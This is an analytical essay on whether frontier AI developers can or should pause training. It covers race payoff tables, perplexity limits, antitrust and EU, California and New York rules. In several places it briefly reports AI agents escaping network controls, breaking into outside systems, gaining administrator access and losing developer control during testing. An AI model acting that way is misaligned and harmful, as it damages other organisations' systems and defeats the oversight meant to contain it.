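The rule for weighing a delay did not account for rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, mainly because of its rivals. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026).

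Anthropic argues that a developer that holds back alone loses its position, and that its pause could make the world less safe because the least careful developers would then set the pace. A company might accept losing its position for everyone else's sake, but it would have no reason to pause if it thought that doing so would make everyone less safe.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two companies, Ash and Birch, have equally advanced models, and each must decide whether to delay its next training run. The figures here are invented. The market is worth 10. The companies split it evenly if both delay or both continue, but if only one continues, it takes 9 and leaves the other 1. Each company that continues also adds 3 to each company's expected loss from a disaster.

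| | Birch holds | Birch continues |
|---|---|---|
| Ash holds | Ash 5, Birch 5 | Ash −2, Birch 6 |
| Ash continues | Ash 6, Birch −2 | Ash −1, Birch −1 |

Ash does better by continuing whatever Birch does. It gets 6 instead of 5 if Birch holds, and −1 instead of −2 if Birch continues. Birch is in the same position, so both continue and get −1, although each would have got 5 if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a similar table to criticise it, and warns that only the order of the payoffs matters. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

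The result also depends on how dangerous the companies think their own runs are. In the example, continuing always brings a company 4 more in revenue and adds 3 to its expected loss. If Ash thought its run added 5, it would hold regardless of what Birch did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for this in a game between two states, where the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence can exceed the benefit of building one first. So two people who agree about how rivals behave can still disagree about whether a race is inevitable if one of them thinks the danger is much greater.

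The table supports Anthropic's claim about position but not its claim about safety. If Ash holds alone, it is worse off overall, but everybody else benefits because each company's expected loss from a disaster falls from 6 to 3. A lone pause would increase the danger only if Birch became more dangerous when Ash stopped, perhaps because it no longer had Ash's safeguards to copy. If Birch's run then added 7 instead of 3, the expected loss would rise from 6 to 7.

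### What a conditional promise changes

Ash could instead promise to hold as long as Birch verifiably holds, and to continue otherwise. If Birch believes this, it can no longer get 6 by continuing alone. It has to choose between 5 (both hold) and −1 (both continue), so it holds, even though neither company has become more generous.

In a June 2026 essay on AI systems that build their own successors, Anthropic wrote "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the passage. The statement is an expectation rather than a promise, and Anthropic's safety policy doesn't require it to match a rival's pause. A pause by every rival might still trigger one of the policy's existing duties, since Anthropic could then have clear evidence that nobody else would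 soon have a highly capable model.

Conditional promises can fail even when both sides mean them. If Ash and Birch each wait for the other to stop first, both continue, so they need to agree on a date to stop. Birch also has to believe that Ash won't cheat, because Ash would still get 6 instead of 5 by continuing in secret.

How much a company gains by cheating depends on how quickly the other side notices. Treat the figures in the table as monthly payoffs, and suppose Ash takes two months to discover that Birch has broken a 12-month pause. If Birch cheats from the start, it gets 6 a month for two months and −1 a month for ten, or 2 in total, compared with 60 for keeping its word. But with two months left, Birch gets 12 by cheating and 10 by keeping its word. The agreement therefore holds for most of the year and begins to fail when about ten weeks remain, unless the companies can extend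 it or expect to need each other's trust again.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds a similar weakness in a more detailed model of a 36-month mutual pause. The developer in second place would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start, but only about four by month 32, as compute accumulates. In the baseline case, with matched safety research, both sides have enough reason to keep the agreement until about month 25. The 12-month figure and the second-place developer's initial six-month lag are assumptions, so the exact dates mean little. But the pattern is plausible and suggests checks on a long pause should become more frequent over time.

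### How much of a lead a pause gives away

The leading US companies are only a few months apart, so a leader that delayed training for six weeks might stay in front, but one that held off for four months would probably lose first place to its nearest rival. That rival need not be the least careful developer. If OpenAI overtook Anthropic, for example, it would have its own safety cases and rule about Critical models. A developer with much weaker protections would take longer to reach the front. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is therefore a poor one when the pause is two months, though it is a good one when the pause is two years.

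*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the leader's choice as a game between two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from zero to a maximum speed. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm's technology exceeds what safety research can handle, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. In one pattern of play, the follower always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Pausing alone makes sense for a while because the follower adds no danger until it draws level.

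This helps answer the claim that a lone pause achieves nothing, but the model uses a single level of safety for both firms. Anthropic worries that the follower is more careless, in which case its models could be dangerous before they matched the leader's. The game also has a worse outcome, in which both firms always race because each expects the other to. This can happen even if safety research progresses almost as fast as capabilities can. Tied firms also race instead of pausing once they are far enough beyond the safe level, because each further step adds less danger than the one before.

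A short pause shouldn't prevent a developer from doing safety research, either, since the developer can move staff into that work, as Anthropic did. But a company that stayed behind for years would have less revenue and no access to the newest problems.

### Whether rivals follow

Companies have quickly copied each other's less demanding safety measures. *‘We must slow the pace’* (Financial Express, 2026) reported that when Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do so too. Amodei thinks competition for staff explains much of this copying. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

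Companies can also copy a weaker promise. Williams and Freund worried that others would use Anthropic's 2026 policy change as an excuse to loosen their own commitments, though they still thought honesty was better than leaving in place promises the company wouldn't honour.

There is little sign that rivals follow when a developer holds back training. OpenAI paused in September and Anthropic announced its delay ten weeks later, but Anthropic didn't present the delay as a response to OpenAI. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both companies had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic said in the registration document for its share sale that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model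 development or release timelines". Anthropic announced the delay soon after the shares began trading.

There is no good evidence that rivals speed up when another company pauses. A company that already uses all its chips can't easily go faster, although it may win customers from the one that paused. The leader's pause might even slow some followers. Amodei concedes that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence on safety but also accelerates the field, and a company that learns from the leader's models has less to learn from when the leader pauses. Nobody seems to have measured how much this slows followers.

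Racing can also stop safety work from spreading. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between states would shorten the time available for safety research, promote secrecy and make it harder for states to cooperate on that research. Such secrecy is a problem for a developer that justifies staying ahead by the example it sets, because others can copy only the practices they can see.

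### The 2023 letter and the July 2026 petition

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling on every developer to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it (reallyducksoup, 2025). Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed and no company paused. The letter gave developers no reason to expect that their rivals would pause too.

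Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks the idea made little sense at the time because developers wouldn't have known what to do with the extra months. He compares studying the alignment of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His point is fair for research into how agents misbehave, but six months would still have helped developers secure model weights or write better tests.

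*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause work on it and notify other developers, who would pause development of similar models. Work would resume once the developers had dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

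By July 2026 many people inside the companies wanted at least the option of slowing down. More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to the statement's text, every company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

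This request was much more cautious than the one in 2023. The signatories didn't ask anyone to stop, and a company could endorse the statement without changing its next training run. OpenAI endorsed it, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement that thezvi quotes. Axios reported that Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, spoke more urgently, telling people that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

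### Amodei's three steps

According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), Amodei thought in January 2026 that slowing AI was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By 12 September he had changed his mind, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

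He proposed that each frontier company first give embedded evaluators lasting access to its work. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He hopes this could gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

This order makes sense because embedded evaluators barely reduce a company's lead, so it can accept them without waiting for anyone else. They could later give rivals a reason to believe the company's promises, and a conditional promise to hold back is worth very little without something of this kind.

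A week earlier, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had asked the companies to work together. In their letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published, they wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe caused by the rush to build more capable systems. Musk said Amodei was right, and Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. But both Amodei and Altman said pacing didn't mean stopping. Altman expected progress to remain rapid and described pacing as accepting the burden of measures such as safety cases and monitoring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The chief executives therefore agreed on the term "pacing" more than on how much to slow down.

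### Pachocki's common limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they have better ways to monitor AI.

His figures are for log-perplexity, another name for the loss, which OpenAI measures on a sample of internal code kept out of the training data. Code is fairly predictable, so these losses are lower than they would be for ordinary prose. The middle column below converts each figure into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

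| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

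The step to 0.76 impressed Pachocki most. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and after it upgraded to a model at that level, the model began producing important solutions one after another. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. Better pretraining would then produce models even better at improving it, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up.

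He therefore proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. They could then move on to another limit with another milestone. He also wants them to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68–0.70 range, and to attack one another's safety arguments for them, before anyone uses one.

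Perplexity has a practical advantage that Pachocki could have emphasized more. Pretraining loss is the one result that developers can forecast reliably before a run begins, so a company could tell in advance whether its next model was likely to cross the limit. It could also check the loss throughout the run and stop if the model crossed the limit. A perplexity limit would therefore suit the decision to start pretraining, which OpenAI's published guidelines on safety cases don't cover.

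### What is wrong with perplexity

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses gains made outside pretraining, notably from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

Models are hard to compare partly because companies split text into tokens differently. If one model splits a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss (log-perplexity) of 0.80 per token, its total loss is 800. If another splits the file into 1,250 tokens with an average loss of 0.68, its total is 850, so it predicts the file worse despite its lower average. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests comparing bits per byte instead. The first model then scores about 0.29 and the second about 0.31, so the better predictor has the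 lower score.

The unknown floor matters because it determines how much of the avoidable loss a given reduction removes. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove a sixth of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.40, but more than a third if it were 0.60. Pachocki expects small reductions close to the floor to bring larger gains in intelligence, so each new limit might have to allow a smaller step than the last.

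The most damaging objection to a shared limit is that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining. thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. A limit a little below GPT-4's score would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.2, a generally stronger model. Pachocki says the limit should also use other measurements, but he hasn't said which ones or how much weight to give them. Without them, a developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put all its spare compute into RL.

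Other critics question how to interpret the numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but says OpenAI admits its sample is small. Researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

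The proposal has supporters too. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. A colleague, writing in a personal capacity, thought it was much better than compute, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently, which a compute cap wouldn't limit.

Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's test data and tokenizer. It said this was in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Such comparisons could replace some of the guesswork about who is ahead, at least in pretraining. Anthropic hasn't published its scores. thezvi thinks securities law may be the reason, since the company is in a quiet period until 14 December after its share sale.

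Microsoft agreed to share its progress, but that doesn't commit it to stopping at a certain score. The Vanguard USA (2026) found no report of another developer accepting the limit. Reuters reported that Altman supports it and called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. But there is still no agreed limit, and Pachocki hasn't proposed a number or a date. He expects new abilities in the 0.68–0.70 range, but didn't say the first limit should be there.

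### The OpenAI essay of 30 November

Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published "People must remain in control of the future". They want to limit how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, though those limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they favour basing these thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and want the test for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

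The limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because a system far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. This goes further than Pachocki's argument, which holds that better monitoring is enough to let developers continue.

Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI held back its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their conclusion that shared standards are essential to keep more cautious companies from falling behind. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that they also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

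In its June essay, Anthropic said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. OpenAI has now suggested a kind of trigger and a kind of condition for lifting the pause, but no adjudicator. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the payoff table's terms, OpenAI has said it would prefer both companies to hold, but it has not yet made Birch any worse off for continuing.

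On the same day, Amodei proposed that the law should set the pace. This is the main difference between the two companies' plans, since OpenAI's relies on an agreement among developers. According to Diario TI, Amodei also welcomed OpenAI's metric as a step towards a common measure.

### Whether competitors may agree to stop

An agreement among developers to pause could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's basic antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against their harms, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without considering any justification. Felstead argues that a joint pause could count as such an agreement, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

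The legal risk depends on how companies arrange a pause. A company that chooses to pause on its own, even under public pressure, faces little risk because it hasn't agreed to anything. A signed agreement to pause is the riskiest option. Felstead thinks separate contracts between each company and the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses, would be easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

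Notifying rivals, checking their conduct and penalising anyone who defects would make a conditional promise to pause more credible, but would also help an antitrust plaintiff show that the companies had an agreement. The companies could not count on safety as a defence, because the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to outsiders, but a company's lawyers may not want to take that chance, since a plaintiff who wins can collect three times its damages.

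Altman has said that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption, whereas Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Both can be right, because Altman was talking about starting to give the public confidence through measures such as independent auditors, which don't limit what a company produces. Pachocki's proposal is much closer to the kind of agreement that worries Felstead, because each company would promise not to build a better model until a condition was met. OpenAI could announce a limit for itself with little legal risk, but a limit on one company would not ease the competitive problem.

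The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked the agencies to protect joint safety work. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation. But he doesn't want a general exemption, because a joint pause could be a cover for ordinary collusion. Companies that stopped developing new models together would save a lot of money while still selling their existing ones.

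### Chinese developers

An agreement among US companies would still leave out China. Axios reported that US developers and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, and that open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) are closing the gap. Amodei wants any slowdown to preserve the US lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also supports stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another's outputs.

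If those measures work, they give US companies more time to hold back together. If the companies were all at least eight months ahead of Chinese developers, they could pause together for up to about eight months before anyone overtook them, or longer if the followers were short of chips. A joint pause answers the competitive argument better than asking one company to stop alone, because no US company would lose ground to its domestic rivals.

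Chinese developers' views of these proposals are much less clear. None appears to have said publicly whether it would accept a perplexity limit, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises the same question about open-weight developers generally. A company that is behind has less reason to agree than one that is level with the leader. Suppose a pause would freeze Birch's market share at 2, but it could catch up and get 5 by racing. If Birch thought each company's run added only 1 to its expected loss, it would get 3 if both raced and only 2 if both paused. It would then race even if Ash promised to stop.

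Chinese developers might value a joint pause more if they came to believe the danger was greater, or if the terms let them catch up during it. Amodei's plan gives them little chance to catch up, since it combines coordination on safety with chip controls meant to keep them behind. He has welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both governments learn how dangerous the technology is, but it wouldn't require anyone to pause a training run.

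## What does the law require before or during training?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the AI safety laws of California and New York require a developer to get permission before starting a training run. These laws apply to models in training mainly by requiring companies to notify officials, publish safety plans and report accidents. At the end of November 2026, the United States had no federal law on frontier AI safety. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described federal legislation as largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

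### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their compute well ahead, so they will usually know before pretraining begins. If a developer decided on 1 October to start a run of 10^26 operations in December, it would have to notify the Commission by 15 October, although the run would not cross the threshold until it was a tenth complete.

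Notification is not an application. The developer can start training without waiting for a reply.

Under Article 55, the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks (including those that come from developing it), report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. However, Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines reconcile the two articles by counting a model's life from the start of its large pretraining run, so the duties cover training if the model is intended for the EU market. A model that only the developer's own staff will ever use may fall outside the Act. That could be a serious gap, because most of the activity behind the Hugging Face break-in came from a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release.

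The Commission has no express power to stop a training run. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. An order to reduce risk could arguably interrupt further training of a model already on sale, but it is poorly suited to stopping the training of a new one. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

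### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The Act's duties are broad, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still show the Commission in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The Code comes closer than the Act to a rule about training. Signatories agree to run lighter tests throughout a model's development, at trigger points they define in advance, such as a date, an amount of training compute or a new stage of development. They also agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must act to reduce them before it proceeds.

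A signatory to the Code that judged the risks of a half-trained model unacceptable would have to pause training until it had fixed the problem. But the company writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as it does under its safety framework. The Commission can challenge a poor assessment, though probably after the fact, and the Code itself imposes no fines.

### California's SB 53

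California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any developer that has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one. The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and operations from reinforcement learning and other later training count toward it as well as those from pretraining. The law therefore covers a company from the first day of a run it intends to take past the threshold.

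The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, secures unreleased weights and handles risks from internal use. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. Those two decisions are the last of the five points at which a developer can hold work. The law does not require a similar review before pretraining, at a checkpoint or before a large RL run.

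SB 53 could still make a promise to stop training enforceable, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If that framework required a halt at a certain capability level and the company kept training, it would break the law. But the company could change the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could also leave its strictest promises out of the framework. thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its RSP. Breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP might therefore not breach this part of the law. The ban on materially false statements about managing catastrophic risk is wider and could still apply if Anthropic misled the public about what it was doing.

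Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 defines such an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's research model got past network controls on 20 September, it sent a chatbot 19 questions and hurt nobody. OpenAI published an account of the incident, but SB 53 probably did not require the company to report it.

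SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a training run. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about five hours of computing for a developer whose cluster costs $5 million a day, as in the earlier illustration. The penalty may still hurt the developer's reputation, but it won't do much to offset the commercial reasons for starting early.

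### New York and the other states

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it can cover a model before release.

The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act much closer to California's law. New York adopted California's compute threshold and dropped a test based on training costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It also adopted the $500 million revenue test for large developers. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison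 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York still gives developers less time to disclose an incident, 72 hours against California's 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Faster reports could be useful during training. If an agent escaped on the second day of a 50-day RL run and the incident was reportable, New York's regulator would learn of it in the first week, while California's might not until the run was a third complete. But New York's regulator still couldn't order the run to stop, and the law's definition of an incident has a similar exception for tests. According to IRMI, the law gives private citizens no right to sue, so only the attorney general can enforce it.

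New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* acknowledges that safety depends partly on developers taking due care while they develop models. California's law contains almost the same passage. In both laws, the passage expresses the legislature's intent and doesn't create a duty that a prosecutor could enforce against a developer for a careless training run.

A second California bill, SB 813, would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. Lehane endorsed it for OpenAI on 9 September, after the legislature had passed it and sent it on to Governor Gavin Newsom. It is unclear whether Newsom signed it. As Lehane describes it, the bill would create assessors but not give them power over a training run. Lehane also endorsed AB 1405, which would set standards of independence and transparency for AI auditors.

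Lehane lists Illinois's SB 315 with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as state measures that OpenAI supports. He hopes that states will converge on common safeguards and that Congress will later write them into national law. He doesn't say what the Illinois measure requires, and OpenAI's support isn't evidence that it restricts training, because the California and New York laws don't restrict training either.

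### The White House Accord and its predecessor

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their plans to train models using more than 10^26 operations, their measures for protecting the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order gave the government early notice of a training run but no power to block it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

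The Trump administration has since relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

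Under the Accord, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", and to ensure that the models don't hack or gain unintended access to other systems, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team must check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator must assess them, and an independent board committee must receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

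Those commitments would cover an RL run like the one that reached the internet on 20 September. But the Accord doesn't set a capability threshold, state when a company should stop training or penalise a company that breaks the agreement. It also lets each company choose its own auditor and doesn't specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could monitor a run well, find something alarming, report it to the board and continue training without breaking the agreement.

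| Instrument | Does it apply before release? | Main duties | Can an authority stop a run? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the model is headed for the EU market | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | No express power; the Commission can restrict sale | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | Test at trigger points; proceed only if risks are acceptable | No | None of its own |
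| California SB 53 | Yes, once training starts | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents and internal-use risks | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Publish safety protocols; disclose incidents within 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Yes | Monitor training; have controls audited; report to a board committee | No | None |

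The federal government can put pressure on a developer even without an AI safety law. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The suspension affected finished models rather than a training run.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A court might restrict training before any regulator does. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. His two claims reportedly rest on general laws much older than SB 53.

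One claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The other claim is that unsafe development, training and testing amounted to a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the harm from unsafe testing to companies, public bodies and people online could outweigh its value to society.

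According to the complaint, OpenAI reported to the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control, not cyberattacks, and nobody has independently confirmed it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

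Bonta is seeking an injunction that would make OpenAI change its practices, and he wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court also counted misleading statements to individual customers. The injunction matters more for training. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that it would require OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If OpenAI ignored those requirements, it would be disobeying a court order.

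OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint about being singled out has some basis, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into outside systems. But similar incidents at other companies don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI knew its testing environment was flawed, which will probably matter more in court. No judge has ruled on the claims.

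Even if California wins, a lawsuit is a slow way to control training. Bonta filed this one almost four months after the incident became public, and by then OpenAI had paused and restarted its largest run. The threat of a similar case might still make other developers more careful before they start training.

### Amodei's proposal for a power to block training

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would fill most of these gaps. It would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles, and all of them bear on training in some way:

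- A developer would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's, on the model of banking supervision.
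- A much more capable model could not help develop the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds. A developer could not train or deploy models beyond them without matching improvements in safety.

The agency might be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Amodei prefers such thresholds to a cap on computing power but doesn't propose any values. The waiting period is a longer, compulsory version of the 14-day trial that Anthropic has announced for itself.

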